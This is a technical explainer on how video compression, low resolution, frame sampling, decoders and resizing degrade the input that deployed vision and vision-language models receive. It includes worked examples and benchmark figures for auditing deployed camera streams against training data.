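# Compression, low resolution and low frame rate: when a deployed vision model sees worse input than it was trained on

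## How a scene becomes the input of a vision model

A vision model is a program, trained on examples, that takes pictures or video and returns a judgement about them, such as a label for the whole picture, boxes around the people in it or, from a vision-language model, an answer in words. Developers mostly train and test such models on selected pictures and clips of good quality. Operators then run them on ordinary camera footage, which is impaired by compression, low resolution or a low frame rate. Impaired input rarely causes an error message. The model returns its label or boxes in the usual format, and only their accuracy changes.

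Much of the loss happens after the sensor, in software that an operator can often reconfigure without touching the camera. The term "sensor impairment", which people often use for all of this loss, is therefore misleading.

### Basic terms and an example camera

The resolution of a picture is its width and height in pixels. It limits how much detail the picture can hold, but a two-megapixel picture taken with a badly focused lens is still blurry. Frame rate is the number of pictures, or frames, per second. A video system has two frame rates, the camera's and the rate at which the model samples frames from the video. The camera's rate can easily be thirty times the model's.

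A codec is the method that compresses pictures or video and decompresses them again. JPEG is the familiar one for still pictures; H.264 and its successor H.265 do the same work for video. Bitrate is the amount of compressed data per second of video, usually in megabits (millions of bits) per second. Since the same bitrate may have to describe a small picture or a large one, engineers also work out the bits per pixel:

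bits per pixel = bitrate ÷ (width × height × frame rate)

The number of bits per pixel in a still picture is the file size in bits divided by the number of pixels. A 1,000 by 1,000 pixel JPEG of 250,000 bytes, or two million bits, has 2 bits per pixel. The same picture uncompressed, with eight bits each for red, green and blue, has 24.

The running example is a camera that records 1920 by 1080 pixels at 30 frames per second, with a horizontal field of view of 90 degrees. It compresses its video with H.264 at 4 Mbit/s and films a person 1.7 m tall from 40 m away.

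### Inside the camera

Light from the person passes through the lens and falls on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. The strength of the recorded signal depends on the light in the scene, the shutter time and the gain (electronic amplification). *RAWild* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in unprocessed sensor data, groups these three factors together as exposure. In poor light the camera needs a longer shutter time, which smears anything that moves, or a higher gain, which amplifies noise along with the picture. In strong light the brightest areas can all reach the maximum value, which erases the differences between them. Each cell also combines all the light that reaches it into one value, so no later processing of that single frame can separate two details that fall on the same cell.

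Most colour sensors record only one colour per cell, through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters. *FreqAdapt* (2026) lists the usual steps by which the camera's processor turns this into an ordinary picture. The processor subtracts the signal that the sensor gives in total darkness, corrects any unevenness in its response to light, and fills in defective pixels from their neighbours. It then estimates the two missing colours at every pixel ("demosaicing"), sharpens the edges and rounds each value to one of 256 levels (8 bits). Two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are therefore estimates. Sharpening increases contrast at edges without adding detail, so two cameras with different sharpening settings will give a model different outlines of the same person.

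### What the codec does

Lossy compression stores an approximation of the picture and permanently discards the rest. The encoder, the part of the codec that compresses, first separates brightness from colour. Human eyes see less detail in colour than in brightness, so for each two-by-two square of pixels, ordinary H.264 video keeps four brightness values but only two colour values. At eight bits each, these six values take 48 bits, or 12 bits per pixel, which is half the original 24. This reduction happens before the main part of the compression begins.

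Next, the encoder cuts the picture into small blocks and rewrites each block as a set of frequencies, with one number for its average level, a few for gradual changes across it, and the rest for finer and finer patterns. This step is practically reversible, but the encoder then rounds the numbers, which loses detail. Suppose five of a block's numbers, from coarse to fine, are 83, 41, 9, 4 and −3. With a rounding step of 20, they become 80, 40, 0, 0 and 0, and a run of zeros takes up almost no space. With a step of 10, the third number would become 10 instead of 0. The codec's quality setting controls the step size. Fine patterns usually have small numbers, so rounding removes details like the weave of a jacket or the strokes of distant lettering first. With larger steps, the edges of the blocks may also start to show.

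Video codecs save much more data by using the similarity between one frame and the next. Schäfer, Wiegand and Schwarz (2003) explain that an H.264 encoder typically codes the first picture of a sequence from its own content alone. For most later pictures, it searches for a similar block in a frame it has already coded, stores the displacement, and adds a correction that goes through the same transform and rounding. If the correction rounds to zero, the decoder repeats the old block. A blank wall therefore takes almost no data. But the correction for a distant person's slight movement can also round to zero, and then the frame shows the person in a position from a moment earlier.

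The H.264 standard defines how a decoder must read the data but leaves the encoder's choices open, so two cameras specified as "H.264 at 4 Mbit/s" can differ visibly in quality. At a fixed bitrate, quality also varies with the scene. Rain, a moving crowd or noise from high gain at night all take more bits to encode, so the encoder has to round everything more coarsely to stay within its limit.

### From the network to the model

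The compressed video travels over a network, which may lose some of the data. Because most frames depend on earlier ones, a single loss can corrupt every frame until the next self-contained one. Some systems lower the bitrate, resolution or frame rate when the network is congested. A recorder between the camera and the model may also decode the video and compress it again.

A decoder then rebuilds the pictures. H.264 specifies exact whole-number arithmetic for decoding, so every correct decoder returns the same frames from the same data. The JPEG standard is less strict. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) points out that TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, used either a fast or an accurate decompression method depending on the system it ran on. Libraries also differ in how they convert brightness-and-colour values back to the red, green and blue values that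 most models expect, so even two correct decoders can produce slightly different colours.

The software then fits the picture to the model. For image classification, it commonly crops and resizes the picture and rescales its values. One common crop keeps only the central 87.5 per cent, so anything at the edge of the view never reaches the model. Resizing can discard far more detail. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one existing pixel for each new one, while bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest. When the picture shrinks a great deal, even four pixels may be a small part of the area that each new pixel represents, and much of the camera's resolution can be lost. *SysNoise* (2023), a study of mismatches between training and deployment software, tested object detectors that took pictures of at most 1333 by 800 pixels, so a full-HD frame of 1920 by 1080 would have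 been too large for them.

### Choosing frames and cutting them into tokens

A detector can process frames one at a time, but a video language model, which answers questions about a whole clip, has to fit the clip into a limited number of tokens (the units of data a language model processes). It usually does this by dropping most of the frames. Google's Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, which is one in thirty from the example camera, and Google warns that fast action may lose detail. Each frame becomes 258 tokens, or 66 at the low-resolution setting. These settings vary between products and need checking for the exact model in use. For example, Google Cloud's *Video understanding* gives a default of 70 tokens per frame for one model.

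Other models are given quite different input, even when they are compared on the same videos. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, sampled two frames per second for the open model Qwen3-VL and capped the total number of pixels at about that of ten full-HD frames. For InternVL3.5, it took 32 frames from each video, whatever its length, and resized each to 448 by 448 pixels, which loses more horizontal than vertical detail in a widescreen frame. Some recent Gemini models offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model picks the parts of the video to load and adjusts frame rate and resolution to the question, so two test questions about the same clip may run on different frames. Google claims that this mode uses up to 88 per cent fewer tokens and gives about 7 per cent higher quality on long videos.

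The last step divides each frame into small squares, or patches, and turns them into tokens. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that accepts pictures at their native resolution and produces more tokens for larger ones. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the formula:

tokens = (height × width) ÷ (16 × 16 × 4)

The patches are 16 pixels square and the model merges four of them into one token, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. A picture of 896 by 896 pixels makes 784 tokens. In the preceding model, Qwen2.5-VL, the patches are 14 pixels square and the same picture makes 1,024 tokens. A token is a long list of numbers and can hold much more than the average colour of its square, so it can still represent an object smaller than that square, but the same numbers must also represent whatever surrounds the object.

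Some models also encode frames in pairs. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames*, inspected 16 open models and found that eight, including Qwen3-VL, very nearly add the two frames together. This is harmless for neighbouring frames of a 30-frame video, but when the sampled frames are more than about two seconds apart, the sum superimposes two different scenes. Encoding every frame separately, which doubles the number of tokens, raised accuracy on such videos by 2.4 percentage points for Qwen3-VL and 3.8 for GLM-4.1V.

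With a fixed number of tokens, more frames mean fewer pixels in each. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) compared 16 frames at full resolution with 64 at half and 256 at a quarter of the width and height, each using about 5,760 tokens. The 256 small frames did best overall on long videos. With them, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gained between 5 and 10 per cent over its default on three benchmarks. Tasks that depend on fine detail did better with fewer, sharper frames. Seeing a person 40 m away seems to be a task of that kind, so a default tuned on long-video benchmarks may suit it badly.

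### How to score a detector

To measure how much any of these steps worsens a model's performance, a tester needs a score. For object detection, the score starts from intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a person is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the model draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6.

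Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, describe how such overlaps turn into a score. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with a true box exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. The tester ranks all the predicted boxes by the model's confidence and works down the list, noting precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Say the test pictures contain three people and the model returns four boxes:

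| Rank | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.80 | no | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.60 | yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.30 | no | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The first person contributes ⅓ × 1.00, the second contributes ⅓ × 0.67, and the third, whom the model never found, contributes nothing, so the average precision is 0.56. (Published versions smooth the curve in slightly different ways.) Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean over all classes of object. If the same model scores 0.80 on cars, its mAP over the two classes is 0.68. The method gives no credit for places where the model rightly drew no box because, as *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) notes, detection has no true negatives to count, since there is no list of all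 such places.

Two published mAP figures may not be directly comparable. The mAP for COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is an average over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, according to *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*. This is much stricter than using a threshold of 0.5 alone, since the box above with an IoU of 0.6 would pass at 0.5 but fail most of the others. COCO also has a separate score for objects with an area smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, which is useful for distant people. Some tools, such as the library Detectron2, report mAP from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1.

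### Distribution shift

A model's score applies to the kind of input it was tested on. When deployed input differs in kind from the training input, researchers call it distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of such shifts from outside the laboratory. A model that labels 90 per cent of sharp pictures and 60 per cent of blurred ones correctly would score 88.5 per cent on a test set where 5 per cent of the pictures are blurred. The same model would score 66 per cent on a camera where 80 per cent of the frames are blurred.

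Shift and impairment are separate, though they often occur together. Heavily compressed video is impaired, but it is not a shift for a model trained on such video. A new camera that takes sharper pictures than those in the training set causes a shift without impairment. When a model scores lower, only retraining it on the impaired input can show how much of the drop comes from lost detail and how much from the model being unprepared.

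Software alone can cause small shifts. In *SysNoise*, the standard classifier ResNet-50 correctly labelled 76.6 per cent of test pictures when the resizing method matched its training. Accuracy fell to 75.3 per cent with a different library's version of the same method, bilinear interpolation, and to 72.2 per cent with nearest-neighbour resizing. A detector built on the same network had an mAP of 0.374. Changing the resizing method lowered this by 0.011 on average and 0.032 at worst, while changing the JPEG decoder made almost no difference. These are older models, and within a family the larger ones tended to lose less, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems. In any case, using the same decoder and resizing code in deployment as in training is an easy remedy.

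Shifts in the camera itself look more serious. *RAWild* reports that detection accuracy drops sharply when colour temperature, exposure or bit depth differs from the training conditions. However, its detectors work on raw sensor data, and a camera's own processing evens out some of that variation before an ordinary model receives the picture. *SysNoise* also reports a larger loss, 0.107 mAP with all its mismatches combined, but most of that loss comes from changes inside the detector and in the handling of its output, so the figure overstates the effect of poor input.

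## Comparing the deployed video with the training data

Before testing accuracy, the tester should list the steps that produced the deployed video and those that produced the model's training images or clips. This doesn't require labels or running the model. By comparing the two lists, the tester can see which steps differ and therefore which impairments the test has to include.

### Describing the deployed stream

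The tester should take the sample where the model's software receives the video, because a recorder or relay may have changed it after it left the camera. A week is a sensible minimum because it includes nights, a weekend and probably some bad weather. The tester should save the compressed data exactly as they arrive, because exporting them from a video editor would usually compress them again. FFmpeg, a free set of video tools, includes ffprobe, which lists the time, type and compressed size of every frame.

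A tester can read the codec, frame size, frame rate and pixel format (the way colour is stored) from a video file. The file often doesn't record the quality setting, so the tester has to find it in the camera's configuration. LeRobot, a robot-learning project of the company Hugging Face, keeps a record that other operators could copy. According to Hugging Face's *Video encoding parameters*, LeRobot reads the codec, size, rate and pixel format from the finished video, and takes the keyframe interval (the distance between self-contained frames) and the constant rate factor (CRF) from the encoder's configuration. CRF is a quality setting, and a higher number means stronger compression. LeRobot writes the record once, from the first episode, so later changes to the settings aren't recorded. Merging two datasets with different CRF values also leaves the CRF field empty. An operator's own log should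 have a dated entry for every change and name the codec next to each CRF value, because the scale differs between codecs.

The number of times the video has been compressed is harder to establish, because a file's metadata normally covers only the latest encoding. If a recorder takes in a stream at 1 Mbit/s and saves it at 4 Mbit/s, the saved copy has the bitrate of the second encoding and at best the quality of the first. AgiBot World, a robot-data project, converted the test videos for a speed benchmark to H.265 at CRF 24 because its graphics processors could not decode the AV1 codec. This conversion would be easy to miss, and the command also gave every frame a new, evenly spaced timestamp, which would hide any irregular timing in the originals. The best check is to take a copy directly from the camera and compare it with what the model receives. A different codec, frame size or keyframe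 interval means that something in between has re-encoded the video.

The next thing to compare is the strength of the compression. The example camera uses 4,000,000 ÷ (1920 × 1080 × 30) = 0.064 bits per pixel, against 24 before compression. This average doesn't show how compression varies over time. Some cameras hold quality roughly steady and let the bitrate vary, and for these the tester should calculate bits per pixel for each minute and compare hours and scenes. The example camera holds its bitrate at 4 Mbit/s, so the tester should compare the rounding step instead. H.264 stores this step as the quantisation parameter, a number from 0 to 51, and every increase of 6 doubles the step. Stream-analysis software can extract this number. If it averaged 28 by day and 40 by night, the encoder would be rounding four times as coarsely at night.

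At 30 frames per second, timestamps should be about 33 milliseconds apart. In the series 0, 33, 67, 133, 167, one frame is missing between 67 and 133. The network may have lost it, or the encoder may have been too slow. Hugging Face's *Tune it your way* (2026) warns that an encoder that cannot keep up with a live camera may drop frames or stall the recording. Evenly spaced timestamps do not prove that every frame arrived, because some software fills a gap by repeating the previous frame. Filming a stopwatch for a few minutes will reveal these repeats.

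The tester should also check how the model's software picks frames. If it takes every thirtieth frame, the samples are one second apart only while the camera delivers 30 frames per second. Many cameras lower their frame rate in the dark to allow a longer exposure, and at 15 frames per second the samples would be two seconds apart.

Last, the audit needs the size of the objects when they reach the model. It starts from pixel density, the number of pixels that cover one metre of the scene at the object's distance:

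pixel density = picture width ÷ (2 × distance × tan(half the field of view))

For the example camera at 40 m this is 1920 ÷ (2 × 40 × tan 45°), or 24 pixels per metre. The 1.7 m person is therefore about 41 pixels tall in the camera's picture. The model may receive far fewer:

| Resizing before the model | Height of the person |
|---|---|
| None | 41 pixels |
| To fit within 1333 × 800 | 28 pixels |
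| To 448 × 448 | 17 pixels |
| Shorter side to 256 | 10 pixels |

The formula assumes a lens with little distortion and a person near the middle of the picture. Measuring a few hundred real objects in frames after the model's own resizing is more reliable, and it also gives the spread of sizes. Object size strongly affects accuracy, so this may be the most important item in the audit.

### Tracing the training data

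Training images are rarely clean themselves, since most photographs on the web are JPEGs. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) note in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that the images in existing datasets have already been processed, so any compression that researchers add in an experiment comes on top of that processing.

The tools that build datasets alter images further. A common one, img2dataset, turns lists of web addresses into image sets. According to its page on PyPI, an index of Python software, it saves pictures as JPEG at quality 95 by default and re-encodes even those it has not resized. It also enlarges pictures that are smaller than the target size. With a target of 512 pixels, a 300-pixel thumbnail becomes a 512-pixel file with no more detail than before, so the set's nominal resolution can overstate the detail in the images the model learned from.

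The training software can change the images again. FFCV, a library that loads training data faster, writes its own copy of a dataset. The example in FFCV's *Working with images* shrinks any image larger than 256 pixels and stores some images as JPEGs at quality 50. The published dataset may therefore be a poor guide to the images a given model was trained on, so the tester also needs the preparation script.

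Copies of the same dataset can differ widely, as with Kinetics, a widely used collection of YouTube clips labelled with human actions. YouTube compresses every upload again, so a clip has usually been encoded twice before a researcher downloads it. MMAction2's *Preparing Kinetics-[400/600/700]*, the instructions for a popular action-recognition toolkit, includes an optional step that makes a smaller copy of every video for faster decoding. Extracted frames have a shorter side of 256 pixels by default, but users can choose 320 pixels or a fixed 340 by 256, which squeezes a widescreen picture. MMAction2 can save these frames as JPEG, which adds another lossy step. PyTorchVideo, another toolkit, trained and tested its published Kinetics models on videos with a shorter side of 256 pixels, while the data notes for SIGMA, a method for learning from video, specify 320. Copies can also contain different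 clips because YouTube links expire.

The published size of one copy gives a rough estimate of how strongly it was compressed. *Dataset Preparation*, a set of instructions for a copy 256 pixels high, lists 254,404 clips in 132 GB. That is about 0.52 MB per clip, or 0.4 Mbit/s for a ten-second clip. If the typical clip is widescreen at 30 frames per second, this comes to 0.12 bits per pixel, almost twice the example camera's figure. Each pixel of a smaller picture covers more of the scene, so it needs more bits for the same quality. The copy and the camera's video are therefore closer in quality than these figures suggest.

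Robot learning has moved from separate image files to compressed video. Hugging Face's *Scaling robotics datasets with video encoding* reports that its LeRobot versions of existing datasets take up 14 per cent of the original size on average, and some of the originals already contained JPEGs. Up to version 1.5 of the format, LeRobot used H.264 at CRF 23 and kept colour at full resolution. Version 1.6 switched to AV1 at CRF 30 and stored one colour sample for every four pixels, so two copies of a dataset with the same name can differ in codec and colour detail. The version 1.6 settings were still the defaults in July 2026, but users can now change every setting.

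Hugging Face found that policies (models that choose a robot's movements) trained on the videos performed on par with policies trained on images. This evidence is limited, because the three comparisons it names between AV1 and the earlier H.264 all used simulated tasks, one of them with simple geometric shapes. Such scenes have little fine texture for compression to remove. *Robo-DM* (2025), which proposes a different storage format, reports a marginal loss in training performance. Neither result is much evidence of how well a policy would perform a task that depends on small or distant objects.

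Some robot datasets have bitrates close to those of a security camera. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a collection of first-person recordings for robot learning, stores video from six cameras in H.265. It has 412 parts of about 25 hours each and totals 127 TB. If each recording's length is counted once, not once per camera, the average is at most 4.6 Mbit/s per camera. The example camera uses 4 Mbit/s with an older, less efficient codec.

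Deployed video can therefore be better or worse than the training data. A robot trained on AV1 video, for example, gets better pictures in use if it takes frames directly from its camera. The audit should also cover the test set. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) notes that benchmark builders widely use JPEG to save space. It compared the default files with versions at quality 70, 80 and 90, and found that these changes, which people can hardly see, could alter the ranking of vision-language models with similar scores.

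An average for the whole training set can also hide a difference between its classes. Ramos and colleagues examined 47 visual encoders, the parts of a model that turn a picture into numbers. They trained a simple classifier to guess from those numbers which of six levels of JPEG compression a picture had. For encoders trained on pictures paired with text, such as CLIP, the classifier's accuracy could exceed 80 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing. They then labelled each test picture by its most similar training pictures. When all the training pictures had one JPEG setting and the test picture had another, accuracy usually fell only slightly. It fell much more when training pictures from the wrong classes had the same setting as the test picture and those from the correct class had a different one.

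That arrangement was deliberately extreme, but an operator could create a milder version by accident. If all the pictures of intruders came from an old recorder and all the pictures of empty yards came from a new camera, the model could learn to recognise the recorder rather than the intruders. The audit should therefore list the source and compression of the pictures in each class separately.

### The same file through different software

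Even identical files can reach a model as different pixels. *SysNoise* measured this in 2023 on more than 20 image classifiers. Its experimenters trained each model with one decoder and one resizing method, then tested it on the same files with four decoders and up to eleven resizing methods. They also converted the pictures to the brightness-and-colour format that many hardware video decoders output, and back again. The losses in accuracy, in percentage points, include these:

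| Model | Accuracy as trained | Decoder, average | Resizing, average | Resizing, worst | Colour conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40 | 0.41 | 4.02 | 9.31 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.69 | 0.09 |
| ViT-Base | 84.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.27 | 0.97 |

MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, lost up to 9.3 points, so models that run inside cameras could be at similar risk. The transformers ViT-Base and Swin-Base lost more than ResNet-50 from the colour conversion. This matters because video frames nearly always go through a colour conversion, and most current vision-language models are built on transformers.

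The larger drop mentioned earlier, of 4.4 points for ResNet-50 with nearest-neighbour resizing, comes from a separate experiment in which the model had trained with the bilinear method of the Pillow library. When this method shrinks a picture, it averages over the whole area behind each new pixel, and a model trained on such smooth pictures seems to perform badly on jagged ones. The reverse is less of a problem, since a ResNet-50 trained on Pillow's nearest-neighbour pictures scored at least 74.9 per cent with all six methods in that experiment.

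Mixed training reduced the differences further. The training software picked a resizing method at random each time it loaded pictures. The resulting ResNet-50 scored between 75.8 and 76.4 per cent with all six methods, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points, against 0.46 to 2.02 for models trained with a single method. Mixing decoders in the same way reduced the standard deviation across decoders to 0.07 points, from between 0.36 and 0.66 with a single decoder. With Pillow's bilinear resizing, the mixed model scored 0.4 points less than the model trained only with that method. *SysNoise* does not report how well mixed training works for a resizing method left out of the mix, so an operator who knows the deployment software should include its resizing method.

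Repairing the mismatch during use worked badly. TENT, a test-time adaptation method, adjusts a model on the incoming pictures, without labels, by making its predictions more confident. With TENT, ResNet-50's average loss from a change of decoder rose from 0.98 to 4.81 points, and its loss from resizing rose from 0.75 to 4.67. Most other models also did worse. The exceptions were two ViT models under colour conversion, which improved very slightly, and MCUNet with its worst resizing method, where the loss fell from 9.31 to 6.22 points, although MCUNet's average loss from resizing rose. *SysNoise* suggests that these shifts are so small that the adaptation does more harm than the shift itself. Common data augmentations (random changes to the training pictures) reduced the losses from decoders but not those from resizing.

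Many recent vision-language models are also sensitive to a picture's exact size, because they use it to decide how to divide the picture. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models on four benchmarks, using pairs of pictures that differed by one pixel in height or width. The extra pixel changed the number of tiles or the grid of tokens in some pairs, but not in the control pairs. Answers switched between right and wrong 5.59 percentage points more often when the layout changed than when it didn't. Some of those switches were from wrong to right, so the figure does not measure a drop in accuracy.

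Changing only the layout while keeping the picture fixed caused more switches than changing the picture and keeping the layout. In 59 per cent of 300 errors caused by the layout, the model could still read the correct detail when told exactly what to read. A wrong answer after resizing therefore doesn't prove that the detail has gone.

Ordinary camera settings can cross such a boundary. If a model uses 32-pixel tokens and rounds to the nearest whole row, a frame 1,072 pixels high makes 34 rows of tokens and one 1,071 pixels high makes 33. Cropping a caption strip off the example camera's picture could be enough to cross the boundary. The audit should record the exact size of the frames and the number of tiles or tokens they produce, and the operator should keep both fixed. Lin and colleagues found that using the same layout for both pictures of a pair made answers more consistent. Choosing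 the larger layout also raised accuracy by 3 points for MiniCPM-V-4.5 and 2 points for LLaVA-NeXT, but did not help Qwen3-VL. The gains required 38 and 24 per cent more tokens respectively.

Adding blank borders to a picture does less harm than shrinking it, unless the borders make it very wide or very tall. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) added such borders and attributed the loss of information to the shrinking that followed, because models that accept pictures at their native size were barely affected. Borders along only one dimension produced extreme shapes and lowered performance by 5 to 18 per cent. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) shows that an attacker can also exploit resizing, because two full-size pictures that call for different answers can become identical once resized.

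### The comparison for the example camera

Suppose the operator wants an action-recognition model trained on Kinetics to notice when someone in view of the example camera falls. The model receives each frame shrunk to 455 by 256 pixels. Spread over those pixels, the camera's 4 Mbit/s is 1.1 bits per pixel, about nine times the figure for the Kinetics copy described above, although the full-size video has only about half as many bits per pixel as that copy. Shrinking also averages out some of the compression damage. At least by day, compression is probably a minor problem for this model, while the person's height of 10 pixels is probably a serious one.

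The table gives what the camera's specification can supply and marks what the tester still has to measure.

| Fact | Example camera | Kinetics, prepared with MMAction2 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One fixed view, day and night | YouTube clips from many cameras | Sample a full week |
| Codec | H.264, encoded in the camera | Varies; often encoded again after download | Get the preparation script |
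| Quality setting | 4 Mbit/s, fixed; rounding step to be measured | Unknown for the original uploads | Compare day and night |
| Times compressed | Once, or twice if a recorder re-encodes | Usually two or more; one more for a resized copy, one more for JPEG frames | Compare the camera's direct output with the model's input |
| Bits per pixel at stored size | 0.064 | About 0.12 in one copy | Recalculate at the model's input size |
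| Frame size | 1920 × 1080 | Shorter side usually 256 or 320 | Use the size from training |
| Time between frames | 33 ms expected; to be measured | Varies by clip | Count gaps over 50 ms |
| Repeated frames | To be measured | To be measured on a sample | Film a stopwatch |
| Frames the model samples | Depends on the software | Depends on the training configuration | Match the interval in seconds |
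| Height of the person at the model | 10 pixels at 40 m | To be measured on a sample | Test at this size first; consider cropping or a longer lens |
| Decoder and resizing method | To be recorded, with versions | To be recorded, with versions | Use the same code on both sides |
| Differences between classes | To be recorded for any footage used in retraining | To be checked on a sample | List source and compression by class |

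## What compression removes and what it costs in accuracy

Lossy compression removes small differences in brightness and colour first. Detectors of people and vehicles need few of these differences, so moderate compression often reduces their accuracy only slightly. The detail needed to detect small or faint objects, locate body joints or identify generated video is lost sooner.

### One block at two quality settings

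The mechanism is easiest to see in JPEG, because it compresses each picture on its own. At 24 pixels per metre, the arm of the person 40 m away is about two pixels wide in the example camera's picture. In one block of 8 by 8 pixels, before compression, the arm might run straight down the middle with a brightness of 120 against a wall of 150, while a faint horizontal shadow darkens the two middle rows by 6.

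The encoder subtracts 128 from every value and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the block as 64 numbers:

F(u,v) = ¼ × C(u) × C(v) × Σ (f(x,y) − 128) × cos((2x+1)uπ/16) × cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

Here f(x,y) is the brightness in column x and row y, both numbered from 0 to 7, and the sum runs over all 64 pixels. C(0) is 1/√2 and every other C is 1. F(0,0) represents the average brightness. The pattern gets finer across the block as u increases and down the block as v increases.

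For this block, 57 of the 64 numbers are zero. The encoder divides each of the other seven by its own rounding step, listed in a quantisation table, and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies that whole number by the same step. At quality 15, for example, 78 ÷ 33 is about 2.4, which rounds to 2, and the decoder gets back 2 × 33 = 66. The steps below come from the JPEG standard's example table, scaled the way the widely used libjpeg software scales it.

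| Part of the block | Number | Step at quality 75 | Decoded | Step at quality 15 | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, F(0,0) | 104 | 8 | 104 | 53 | 106 |
| Arm, coarse, F(2,0) | 78 | 5 | 80 | 33 | 66 |
| Arm, medium, F(4,0) | −60 | 12 | −60 | 80 | −80 |
| Arm, fine, F(6,0) | 32 | 26 | 26 | 170 | 0 |
| Shadow, coarse, F(0,2) | 16 | 7 | 14 | 47 | 0 |
| Shadow, medium, F(0,4) | −12 | 9 | −9 | 60 | 0 |
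| Shadow, fine, F(0,6) | 6 | 25 | 0 | 163 | 0 |

The reverse transform then turns these numbers back into pixels:

| Version | Top row, outside the shadow | Middle row, in the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 150 150 120 120 150 150 150 | 144 144 144 114 114 144 144 144 |
| Quality 75 | 149 151 148 120 120 148 151 149 | 145 146 144 115 115 144 146 145 |
| Quality 15 | 142 156 147 120 120 147 156 142 | 142 156 147 120 120 147 156 142 |

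At quality 75, both the arm and the shadow survive with errors of one or two levels. At quality 15, all eight rows are identical, so the shadow is gone. The arm is no wider than the shadow is high, and it survives only because its contrast is five times as strong. A sleeve 6 levels darker than the wall, such as a grey one at dusk, would also have disappeared.

The steps are larger for finer patterns because human eyes are less sensitive to them. Codecs built for machines can set other priorities.

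### Blocking, ringing and colour bleeding

Compression also adds detail that was never in the scene. In the quality 15 version, the wall rises to 156 near the arm and falls to 142 at the edge of the block, although the real wall is an even 150. These ripples beside an edge are called ringing. They appear because the encoder dropped or distorted the frequencies that would have cancelled them.

The next block might contain only wall. Its single number, 176, rounds to 3 steps of 53, and the whole block decodes to 148. The wall now jumps from 142 to 148 at the border between the blocks. This false edge, an example of blocking, is as strong as the real shadow that disappeared. H.264 has a filter that smooths block borders, but it can also blur real detail.

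Colour bleeding comes from storing colour at half the image's width and height. The arm covers the fourth and fifth columns of the block, but one colour sample covers columns three and four, and the next covers five and six. Each sample is half arm and half wall, so a red sleeve two pixels wide becomes a reddish band four pixels wide and half as strong. JPEG encoders usually also round colour more coarsely than brightness.

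### Errors that last from frame to frame

In video, a block copied from an earlier frame keeps that frame's errors. If a wall with a pixel value of 150 decodes to 148 and the correction of 2 rounds to zero, the wall stays at 148 in later frames. The next self-contained picture may then decode it to 151. A viewer sees a slight pulse at most, but change-detection software can register it as movement.

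Pearlstein, Patel and Aved produced this effect in still scenes in *Video Coding Layer Optimization For Target Detection*. They made artificial full-HD video with a flat grey, noisy or aerial-photograph background, added weak or strong random noise, and compressed it with H.264 and H.265. Their encoders refreshed the picture in vertical strips, completing a cycle every 15 frames. They then ran a conventional motion detector, which learns what the background normally looks like and marks deviations, on the compressed video.

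When video of a plain grey background with almost invisible noise was compressed with H.265 at a quantisation parameter of 34, the detector marked large moving objects that weren't there. It had learned that the background hardly varied, so it treated the occasional change when a strip of the image was refreshed as movement. H.264 also caused false objects at high quantisation parameters, but H.265 did far worse with strong noise on the grey background. The H.265 encoder often encoded structure from the noise in the refreshed strips, and later frames retained it.

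Up to a parameter of 32, the detector could separate frames with a real moving object, 19 by 15 pixels, from frames without one. In one H.265 test at 34, it could catch every frame with the object only by raising false alarms in about a tenth of the empty frames, or three per second. This detector is not a neural network, but some surveillance systems use a similar one to decide when to run a neural network. In those systems, compression can cause errors before the main model receives any frames.

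### Five tasks before and after retraining

Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2020), in *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression on the Performance*, measured how much accuracy compression removes in five tasks. For four of them, they ran an existing network on pictures at six JPEG qualities. They then retrained it at each of the five lower qualities and tested it again at the same quality. Their networks are old, but the results are still useful because they cover a range of tasks.

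The tasks were object detection, human pose estimation (locating the body's joints), segmentation (labelling every pixel) and depth estimation. In the table, an arrow points from the original network's result to the retrained network's.

| JPEG quality | Detection, mAP | Pose, mAP | Segmentation, mean IoU | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.703 | 0.711 | 0.454 | 0.0588 |
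| 75 | 0.686 → 0.694 | 0.689 → 0.708 | 0.448 → 0.446 | 0.0589 → 0.0560 |
| 50 | 0.666 → 0.692 | 0.655 → 0.678 | 0.438 → 0.431 | 0.0587 → 0.0502 |
| 15 | 0.545 → 0.647 | 0.413 → 0.654 | 0.338 → 0.420 | 0.0599 → 0.0556 |
| 10 | 0.442 → 0.627 | 0.323 → 0.597 | 0.304 → 0.405 | 0.0617 → 0.0528 |
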